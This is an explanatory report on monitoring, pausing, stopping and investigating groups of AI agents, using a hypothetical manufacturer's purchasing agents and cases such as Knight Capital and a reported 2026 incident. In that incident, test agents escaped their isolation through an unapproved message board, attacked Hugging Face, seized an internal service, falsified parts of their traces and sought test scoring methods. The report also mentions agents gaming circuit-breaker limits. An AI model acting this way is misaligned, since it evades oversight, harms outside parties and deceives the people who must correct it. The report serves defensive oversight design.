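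According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), this monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. The user knows best what the agent was supposed to do, so the manufacturer could let buyers dismiss minor alarms about their own purchases, but alarms about payments should go to an overseer who has no stake in the order.

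Alarms can also arrive after the damage is done. OpenAI offers a similar service to businesses that build on its models. Its *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the screening runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the system identifies a concern. OpenAI advises these businesses not to retry blocked work automatically, and to have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended task. For payments, the manufacturer should make the bank transfer wait until the screening has finished.

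## Slowing and stopping agents in time for a person to act

The purchasing agents keep working while an overseer responds to an alarm. The overseer has to notice it, understand what is wrong, decide what to do and then do it. If this takes four minutes, the agents take another 48 outside actions in the meantime:

| Stage | Time | Outside actions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 1 minute | 12 |
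| Understanding what is wrong | 2 minutes | 24 |
| Deciding what to do | 30 seconds | 6 |
| Finding and using the right control | 30 seconds | 6 |
| Total | 4 minutes | 48 |

If software pauses the agents two seconds after it detects the problem, they take an average of 0.4 actions in that time. The damage then stops growing while the overseer works out what happened and decides what to do.

The two seconds don't include anything that happened before detection, and a rule that reacts to the third split order acts only after three have gone through. A quick stop also helps much more with some faults than with others. If one action in 500 is harmful, the 48 actions would include only about 0.1 harmful ones on average, and stopping the agents won't recover money the company has already paid on a forged invoice. The main danger is a burst of harmful actions. If the agents have copied one another's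 trick for splitting orders, and half of their actions now use it, they will place 24 more such orders in four minutes.

### Taking control before understanding the situation

Takeover time is the time from a request or alarm until a person has effective control. The out-of-the-loop problem tends to lengthen it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. In Endsley's later accounts of the experiment, people who had relied on the automation could still report the facts but understood less of their meaning.

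In that experiment the whole program failed. An overseer would probably need longer to see what had gone wrong if the agents were still running and mostly working well.

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from an automated car and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something else, or when the car gave only a visual signal, without sound or vibration.

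But those times generally end when the driver first brakes or steers, which may happen before the driver understands what is happening on the road. In a 2017 laboratory study, Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people traffic clips one to 20 seconds long, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgments of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver could swerve within three seconds without knowing how fast the car in the next lane is approaching.

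People can also misunderstand a system while they are controlling it. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting company, mentions an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

An overseer at the manufacturer can press a pause button within seconds but may need minutes to find out which orders are wrong and why. The company should therefore let overseers pause the agents on suspicion, but require much more evidence before anyone restarts them. Researchers on automated driving distinguish takeover requests that a driver can safely miss from those that lead to a crash if missed. If the agents pause by themselves when nobody responds to an alarm, the result is usually some delay instead of a fraudulent payment.

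### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

The best-known automatic pause came during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The joint report of the two American market regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, traces the fall to one large sale in an already nervous market. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion.

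The company used a program that aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price or time. The program therefore sold more when others traded more, even if they did so because the market was in trouble. High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, were among those who bought at first. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that all intermediaries, fast and slow, never held more than a net 6,000 contracts together, and that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading didn't change as prices fell.

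By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, the exchange's operator, described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second. CME Group said the last six points took five milliseconds, as the falling price set off stop orders. These orders sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, so each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

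The exchange had a safeguard against this kind of cascade. It would pause trading for five seconds if stop orders were about to move the E-mini's price by more than six points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. An auction then set a new opening price. After the pause that day, the market reopened slightly higher, at 1,056.75, and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

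The pause gave buyers time to send orders and gave the exchange a way to turn those orders into a fair price. It didn't require anyone to react within the half-second fall or work out the cause during the pause, which nobody could have done. This was one event, and buyers might have come back anyway, but the price turned so exactly at the pause that the pause probably had something to do with it.

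The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the pause hadn't removed the original cause. The pause also covered only one product. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices that differed by at least 60% from their 2:40 prices.

Both limitations matter for the manufacturer. If a pause blocks payments but lets agents keep placing orders, the company keeps taking on debts. A five-second pause would achieve almost nothing because no outside buyers will arrive to correct a bad purchase, so the pause has to last until a person ends it.

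### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had no such pause on 1 August 2012. The American regulator's order against the firm, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains what happened.

For a new trading scheme that started that day, Knight needed new code in its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy this code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on.

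The old function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting the function. When customers' orders arrived with the switch on, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth sent new orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

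The router produced millions of its own orders from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. These orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

A batch of warning emails went unread at Knight before trading began, but senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. They had much more trouble understanding it, because the account mixed positions from several sources and they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring screen didn't show each account's limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

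They also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technical team looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This exposed the old function on those servers, which then began sending unwanted orders too.

Going back to an earlier version made things worse here because that version contained the fault, though it is a common and often good response to a faulty update. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have delayed the diagnosis but caused no further trades.

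The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit of that size would have tripped almost at once. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had never connected one to the router.

The SEC also criticised Knight for learning too little from earlier errors. In October 2011, one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The firm later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule on controlling access to markets.

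### Limits that trigger a pause

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses activity automatically when a measured limit is crossed. The manufacturer could start with a handful:

| What trips the breaker | What it pauses | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|
| First payments to new accounts exceed €50,000 in an hour | All payments to new accounts | An overseer |
| Orders for a part exceed what the factories need | Orders and deposits for that part | The buyer responsible, with an overseer |
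| Three agents try the same forbidden action within ten minutes | That kind of purchase, for all thirty agents | An overseer |
| The group takes unusually many outside actions in a minute | All outside actions except fraud freezes | An overseer |
| The monitoring software stops working | All outside actions except fraud freezes | Both overseers |

The second breaker resembles the check that Knight's router lacked, which would have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. It would stop a duplicate order for 400 pumps even if no one knew why the agents had placed it. None of these breakers would stop a single forged invoice from a familiar supplier, which still has to be caught by screening and approvals before payment.

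Choosing the threshold is harder than writing the rule. The agents take 12 outside actions a minute on average, with some variation by chance. If the actions are independent of one another, a breaker that trips above 20 a minute will trip by chance five or six times in an eight-hour shift. One that trips above 24 will do so about once every three shifts. Real agents work in bursts, for example when a batch of requests arrives from a factory, so false trips would be more frequent than this. The company should run a new breaker for a few weeks without letting it pause anything and count how often it would have tripped.

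A speed limit is gentler than a stop because the work continues. When a warning sign appears, the manufacturer could slow the group from 12 outside actions a minute to three. If a person took four minutes to respond, the agents would take 12 actions in that time instead of 48. The limit has to apply to the group as well as to each agent, because thirty agents that each keep to one action a minute can still take 30 a minute together, two and a half times the normal rate.

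European trading rules combine several of these controls. Since 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. They must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders across all the markets they trade on. Their trading systems must also disable themselves after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns them back on.

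At the manufacturer, one outside action happens during a five-second delay, so a similar standard for alerts would be reasonable. The rule on repetition would also work well there. After an agent has placed ten orders with the same supplier in an hour, the system could block an eleventh until somebody has looked. But a kill function cancels only orders that haven't gone through, and at Knight the trades went through about as fast as the router could send orders. Delaying payments, even for a few minutes, would give the manufacturer time to cancel them.

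### Releasing changes in stages

Companies can also limit the damage from a new version of an agent by introducing it gradually. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the trading scheme that used the code hadn't started yet. The stages could therefore test only whether technicians had copied the files correctly, and Knight didn't check that properly. A staged release is informative only if the new version does real work in the early stages and somebody examines the results. The European rules require firms deploying an algorithm to set limits in advance on the number of products it trades, the size and number of its orders, and the number of markets it trades in.

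Suppose the manufacturer gives a new version to one of its thirty agents, with a cap on daily spending. That agent takes about 192 outside actions in a shift, and reviewing them all would take 18 minutes of an overseer's time every hour. Those actions would include an average of 0.4 harmful ones if the new version is as good as the old one, and about two if it is five times worse. In one shift, the overseer would see a malfunction like Knight's, but often couldn't tell which of those two cases applied. After five shifts, the expected totals would be about two and ten harmful actions, a difference that is much easier to see if the overseer recognises most of them.

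A version that works well alone may still go wrong when all thirty agents use it, for instance because they all choose the same supplier. The next stage could be five agents working together on the same purchases.

### Making the stop reach every agent

A stop button can fail because it doesn't reach everything that is running. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that deals with much of this problem for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central register of the jobs that use its models in research, including the training and testing of agents. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision by a person or an automated system to pause or stop a job. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, by the French technology journalist Olivier (2026), connects the system with earlier trouble at OpenAI, including an alert that hadn't led to the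 expected stop.

Control Room can stop an agent without its cooperation because the agent has to call its language model again for every new step. A news report in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop. The next time the job calls the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because that software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh each time. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

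If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. This protects against an agent that disables its own off switch, but it also means that a fault in one central system can halt all the research that depends on it. That seems a good trade-off for research, though a hospital or a power company might not accept it.

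The purchasing agents would take seven outside actions in 35 seconds. Those 35 seconds cover only the last stage of the response, after the decision to halt. OpenAI allows up to an hour before that for raising the alert and ruling out a false alarm. If the full hour is used, the halt would make up about 1% of the total response time. Speeding up the investigation would therefore save more time than making the halt instant, except where a monitor pauses the job without waiting for a person.

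Refusing a model's next request also doesn't stop actions already under way. A program that an agent started may keep running, and a queued bank transfer will still go out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) includes sandboxing among the company's other safeguards, meaning that models work in closed environments that limit what they can affect. The equivalent for the manufacturer is to check permission both when an agent calls its model and at the gateway through which every order and payment leaves the company.

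Delegation makes it harder to guarantee that a stop reaches every agent involved. Suppose a planning agent has launched five sub-agents to negotiate with suppliers, and an overseer stops the planner. The sub-agents may carry on, and one may place an order that nobody now needs. Software that automatically restarts crashed programs may also restart the planner. The manufacturer could give every sub-agent the identifier of the purchase it works on, so that one command makes the gateway refuse everything connected with that purchase. It could also issue permissions that expire after a minute unless the parent agent renews them. Even a forgotten sub-agent would then lose its permissions without anyone having to find it.

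The European trading rules similarly require a firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent. Otherwise, the firm couldn't cancel the faulty orders without also cancelling others.

Some agents will be outside an organisation's control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared environments, where no organisation can control the whole system alone. The manufacturer can stop its own thirty agents, but not a supplier's agent that has accepted an order and is already booking a lorry. For that, it would need an advance agreement with the supplier that sets, for example, an hour in which either side can cancel and a cancellation message that both systems recognise.

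### Stopping midway and undoing the work

Stopping can also do harm, as it did when Waymo's waiting cars added to the traffic jams. A purchasing agent might be paused after cancelling the contract with an old supplier but before signing with the new one. If it stays paused over a weekend, a factory could run out of parts.

The company therefore has to define a safe state for each kind of work, in which the work can wait without getting worse. For a payment, this is usually before the money leaves. For a change of supplier, it is either before the agent cancels the old contract or after it has signed the new one. If an ordinary pause comes between those two steps, the agent could sign the new contract, provided a person has already approved it, and then stop. If an overseer suspects that the new supplier is a fraud, the agent should stop immediately and a person should telephone the old supplier.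 The overseer needs two buttons, one that lets the agent finish its current step before stopping and one that stops it immediately.

Designers can also shorten the time during which a pause would do harm. If agents always sign the new contract before they cancel the old one, a pause between the two steps leaves the company with two suppliers for a few days, which costs some money but doesn't stop production.

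Some protections should keep working during a pause. Stopping an agent that freezes suspicious payments along with the other agents would leave the company more exposed. The software that records what the agents did should also keep running.

Undoing completed steps takes more preparation than it seems to. In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job, which they called a saga, into smaller steps and writing a compensating step for each one. If the job fails partway through, the system runs the compensating steps for the work already done. The compensating step for an order is a cancellation, perhaps with a fee. For a deposit, it is a refund request, which the supplier may refuse. No step can compensate for an email that told a supplier the highest price the company would pay.

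Knight's attempted fix shows why an overseer should check before undoing anything. The overseer should know what state the undo will restore and whether that state already contains the fault. If thirty agents have learned a trick from a shared record, restoring yesterday's version of the agents will not help while the record still contains the trick. The overseer should also undo a few actions and check the result before undoing hundreds.

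### What pauses cost

Every pause delays work, and most pauses will be unnecessary because harmful bursts are rare. The total delay depends mainly on the limits. If each accidental pause lasts four minutes, the breaker that trips above 20 actions a minute would stop the agents for about 22 minutes per shift, nearly 5% of the time. The breaker set at 24 would stop them for less than a minute and a half per shift on average. A company that finds pauses too disruptive should first look at where it has set the limits and how narrowly each breaker acts, since pausing orders for one part delays far less work than pausing everything.

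The comparison also has to include rare, large losses. Suppose a four-minute pause costs the manufacturer €100 in delays and the overseer's time, and only one pause in 50 is justified. The breaker then pays for itself if a justified pause prevents more than €5,000 of damage on average. A burst of split orders could easily cost more than that. Knight lost more than $10 million for every minute its router ran, although the total also depended on how it sold the shares afterwards.

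Some evidence from markets suggests that longer pauses needn't do much harm. In March 2020, American exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four days, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and advisers from the industry, so it was judging its own system. It also couldn't observe how the same days would have gone without halts.

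Pauses can also change behaviour before they happen. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, though economists disagree about how strong this effect is. Similarly, if agents can see the limit and their instructions reward finishing quickly, they could keep each order just small enough to avoid the breaker. This is another reason to measure totals per supplier and per part.

A more serious objection is that overseers who don't understand a fault will restart the agents after a pause, and the fault will continue. This does sometimes happen, and it is more likely when a factory manager is on the phone asking for parts. But a pause still gives overseers time to think while preventing further damage. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris suggests that people who have been watching automation need that extra time before they can decide well. Knight's engineers would have had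 the same problem to solve with the router disconnected, but they could have solved it without rushing.

The manufacturer should write down in advance the conditions for restarting after a pause. It could require the overseer to identify the cause, or at least the group of purchases it affects, and show that the other purchases don't have the same fault. Those others can then resume first. If nobody finds the cause within half an hour, the affected purchases stay paused and buyers handle the urgent ones by hand, which works only if the company still has buyers who know how.

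Restarting the agents can cause trouble. After a four-minute pause of the whole group, 48 actions may be waiting, and after an hour, 720. Releasing them all at once would recreate the sudden peaks that overwhelm overseers, and could trip the breaker again. Some will also be out of date, because a price has changed or somebody has already bought the part by telephone. The agents should check each waiting action against current information, then start again at a quarter of their normal speed while an overseer reads the first few orders in full.

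## Reconstructing what a group of agents did

After a loss or a pause, someone has to find out which agents caused the problem and why nobody stopped them. Suppose the manufacturer did pay the €18,000 deposit for parts that will arrive after the supplier's safety certificate expires. The bank's record shows which agent made the payment, but that agent was only paying for an order that other agents had prepared. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and that the effects of a bad decision may appear only many steps later.

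### Keeping what the agents saw

Before anyone restarts the agents or repairs anything, someone should copy the traces to storage that the agents can't change, since restarts and repairs can overwrite evidence.

A trace needs to include each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in at least 21% of them, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Its benchmark includes the inputs, and *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% in attribution from using these full traces.

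In the certificate case, the first agent wrote in its summary that the supplier was certified. Without the document the agent read, an investigator can't tell whether the agent left out the expiry date or never received it. The company would have to change the agent's instructions to fix the first problem and the document search to fix the second.

All this should fit on an ordinary disk, even with the agents' inputs included. The thirty agents write about 5.8 million words in an eight-hour shift, which is roughly 35 megabytes of plain text. One person would need about 400 hours to read those words. Besides keeping the copies of the overseers' screens, the company should record which alarms went off and what the overseers told one another.

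### Putting events in order

Large online services have a similar problem, because one customer's request may pass through dozens of programs. *ThinkFL* (2025), a paper on finding faults in such services, describes the usual solution, called distributed tracing. Each operation leaves a record with its start time, its end time and the identifier of the operation that triggered it. Software can then rebuild the request's full path from these records.

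An investigator can put the purchasing agents' messages in order if each one includes the identifier of the message it answers. Timestamps alone would not be enough, because the agents send two messages a second, and if one computer's clock is a second slow, some replies will seem to come before the questions. If messages also include the purchase identifier that overseers use to stop related agents, the investigator can separate the 100 or so messages about one purchase from everything else that happened that hour.

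These links show which message triggered which, but not which facts an agent relied on. An agent may receive ten facts about a supplier and use only one. The agents could list the sources behind each decision, but someone would have to check those lists too.

### Finding the decisive step

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. Researchers usually define the decisive step as the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success, with everything before it unchanged.

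*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films common to two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table. At step 16, another agent missed the film in tenth place while comparing the rankings, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The decisive error was at step 16, because the table was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake.

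The Who&When benchmark (2025) made this a standard test for AI models. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Deng and colleagues ran the benchmark's three original methods and their own on the same language model, GLM-5.2:

| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
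| Judge one step after another | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the error | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA, which maps how steps depend on one another | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA has one of the best scores so far, but it still picks the wrong step nearly half the time. The results in the last column are less impressive than they look because they allow a guess to be three steps off in either direction. About two thirds of the runs average fewer than nine steps, so that range covers most of the trace.

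Accuracy falls as traces get longer. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested another recent method. It found the exact step in 54.8% of the short runs but only 29.3% of the longer ones, which average 52 steps. It scored 46.7% overall with a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and 46.2% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A purchase that takes about 100 messages is closer to the 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The decisive step in those runs came a median of 48 steps before the end, so an investigator who reads only the last few messages will usually miss it. Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step in 23.6% of these runs, and its answers were off by 35 steps on average.

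An approximate answer can still save time. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of failed software engineering runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. An investigator could start with the step the model picked and the three on either side, then read the rest only if those seven don't explain the failure. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

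### Why some scores are much higher

Some newer results look far better. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, which its creators made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step with the error in 90.9% of the text-based runs. The same method scored 27.1% on another benchmark, where the agents had made their own mistakes.

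Part of the gap arises because the runs with inserted errors are shorter, with about six records each compared with about 27 for the natural failures, so even a random guess would do better on them. Inserted errors can also leave accidental clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning always stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning located 99.7% of the errors.

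Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *ReCast*. Their method scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro but between 27% and 45% on four sets of runs from Who&When and a benchmark of natural failures. They trained it on part of Who&When Pro but not on those four sets, which exaggerates the gap. A company buying such a tool should ask how it performs on natural failures about as long as the company's own when it has not been trained on examples from the same test.

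### Faults without a single culprit

The certificate case doesn't fit the usual definition neatly. The first agent should have passed on the expiry date, but the ordering agent could also have asked for it, and the company could have required it in every handoff. Any of these changes might have prevented the payment. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this with 289 failures that experts could attribute in more than one way.

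Sometimes a group of agents fails because none of them took a necessary action, so no single action was decisive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looked for the first change to a database that made the correct result impossible to reach. Most of the failures it examined had no such change, because the agents had omitted a necessary step. An investigator who searches only for a wrong action will miss this kind of fault.

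It is more useful to list every point at which a correction might have worked, then choose the easiest to fix. The manufacturer can test a suspected cause by replaying the purchase in a closed test system. Agents don't always behave the same way twice, so the manufacturer might run the purchase ten times with the expiry date restored and ten times without it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies would make the tasks succeed.

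### Searching and grouping traces

The method of Luo and colleagues is also a practical way to search a trace backwards from the final result. It keeps everything written by the agent that produced the result, finds the last other agent to act, and follows the relevant material back through that agent's earlier steps. It then adds the instructions and facts that other agents supplied directly.

The software connects steps by looking for handoffs and for distinctive numbers, names or phrases that recur. It ignores anything that appears in more than about a quarter of the records. At the manufacturer, a certificate number would be a good link, but the word "approved" would not.

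When the same model received the full text of every step, its accuracy on the long runs fell from 23.6% to 19.3%, and it processed more than twice as much text. However, the search may leave out the step that matters, and the model then cannot choose it. For example, a search for the expiry date may miss a message that says "valid until the end of the week".

An AI model can sort such messages by meaning. Investigators can then count the messages in each group, see when the group grew and read a few examples in full. This is particularly useful for faults that spread, such as thirty agents copying the same way of splitting orders. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, drawn from more than 1,600 traces. Investigators could use this list as their first set of groups.

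AI investigators may also do better if they can test their ideas. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that examines failed programming runs by executing code and reading error logs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its best version scored 0.83 against human judgments, while people scored 0.93 against each other. Running code didn't help every model, and weaker models too often attributed failures to the task when the agent was at fault.

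### Signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators can't tell from the agents' traces alone why people failed to step in. They also have to establish whether each person's situation awareness failed at perception, understanding or anticipation, because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A clearer display may help someone who missed a signal, but not someone who saw it and thought it was harmless.

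An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how this works. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents communicated through an unapproved channel, an improvised message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what its staff knew beforehand:

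| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use message boards |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert recognised that agents in a hacking test were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders to an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
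| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to the same kind of test | Staff began stopping the runs after about five and a half hours and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The staff who saw the message board in May and June reached the first level of awareness. They don't seem to have fully understood that the board undermined the isolation the tests depended on, or anticipated what the agents might do together. On 17 July, OpenAI knew about the intrusion but treated itself as a possible victim, which was a failure of understanding.

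According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware in early July that the message board existed or that the communication was significant. They therefore lacked even the first level of awareness, although colleagues had recognised the board more than a week earlier. The most important handoff may have been between people, and a crucial fact didn't reach those who needed it, just as the expiry date was lost from the agent's summary.

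### How much hindsight explains

This reading is vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The table makes the warnings look obvious because it leaves out everything else the staff were dealing with. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts led to no incident. It also calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, so the staff had no known precedent. It would be unfair to expect anyone in May to have predicted an intrusion at another company.

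It is fairer to judge people by what they could have concluded from the facts they had. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a channel nobody had approved. That was enough to show that the test was no longer running as designed, even without foreseeing the attack. It is therefore more reasonable to criticise staff for failing to understand the signal than for failing to predict its consequences. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

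It is much less certain that stopping the run in June would have prevented the intrusion. In early July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but agents set up a new message board the day after the tests resumed. A pause would probably have helped only if someone had used it to ask why the agents were communicating.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, so the claim is little evidence of how well the monitoring would handle a different kind of surprise.

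OpenAI is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. With such a rule, an on-call responder doesn't have to judge alone how serious a strange event is. The manufacturer could require overseers to pause the agents and call a named manager whenever agents communicate outside the approved system, even if the messages look harmless.

### Investigating with unreliable help

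Three outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour during six days at OpenAI. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. They didn't examine how OpenAI's staff responded, so information about that response comes from the company's own account.

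They had about 1,300 traces and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many traces were several million tokens long. If each had been only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all.

OpenAI first selected about 285 traces by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search favours agents that took part in the attack and can miss others that helped to organise it. OpenAI later searched for use of the main message board and supplied 1,196 traces, some of which were also in the first set. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the trace of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had traces from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, although most traces had small parts missing.

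The manufacturer could use the same check. If its investigators can trace each of 100 randomly chosen messages to its author, they can be fairly confident that they can trace more than 97% of all messages.

The investigators also had to work out the order of events, because the traces gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They estimated these times and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the traces. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, so those systems may rely on a different record.

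Wijk and colleagues had AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of traces.

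The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in innocent-sounding terms. The first AI analyst didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

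The analysis also had a conflict of interest, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have detected a lie. They thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

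The two investigations also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Both are cheating, but the difference affects what to fix, because hiding the solutions wouldn't remove the reason to look for the scoring method.

For its own investigations, the manufacturer should use a different model from the one its purchasing agents use. Each claim the AI analyst makes needs a link to its source, as with the AI-written summaries on the overseers' screen, and a person should check a random sample, including some cases where the analyst found nothing wrong. If the analyst reports that no other order had a certificate problem, someone should open twenty of those orders and compare the dates.

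## Testing whether the oversight works

Before anything goes wrong, a company can test whether its overseers would stop a harmful action by planting harmless faults in the agents' work and counting how many the overseers catch. It can't calculate a catch rate from real faults, because some may go unnoticed. The manufacturer knows how many forged invoices its overseers stopped, but not how many they missed.

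### A test that an outsider can run

Someone outside the team that designed the oversight should test it, because the designers may choose faults that it handles well. An internal auditor could do this if they can insert faults and read the traces, and if a manager who isn't on shift knows about the test.

1. Agree in writing on the catch rate that each kind of action requires and on the number of faults. Count a fault as caught only if someone stops it while the company can still prevent the harm.
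2. Build a library of faults from past incidents, near misses and the ideas of experienced buyers.
3. Make every fault harmless. The payment gateway should recognise a mark that overseers can't see, and refuse the payment even if everyone approves it.
4. Run the faults through the automatic checks alone and record which ones they stop.
5. Insert the same faults into ordinary shifts at random times, half of them early and half late, without lightening the workload.
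6. Record whether overseers stopped each fault, how long they took, and how many sound actions they held.
7. In a simulator, freeze the work at random moments and ask the overseers what is going on.
8. Also in the simulator, start a burst of faulty orders and time how long it takes until the last agent stops.
9. Tell the overseers about every fault afterwards, and report the results with their margins of error.

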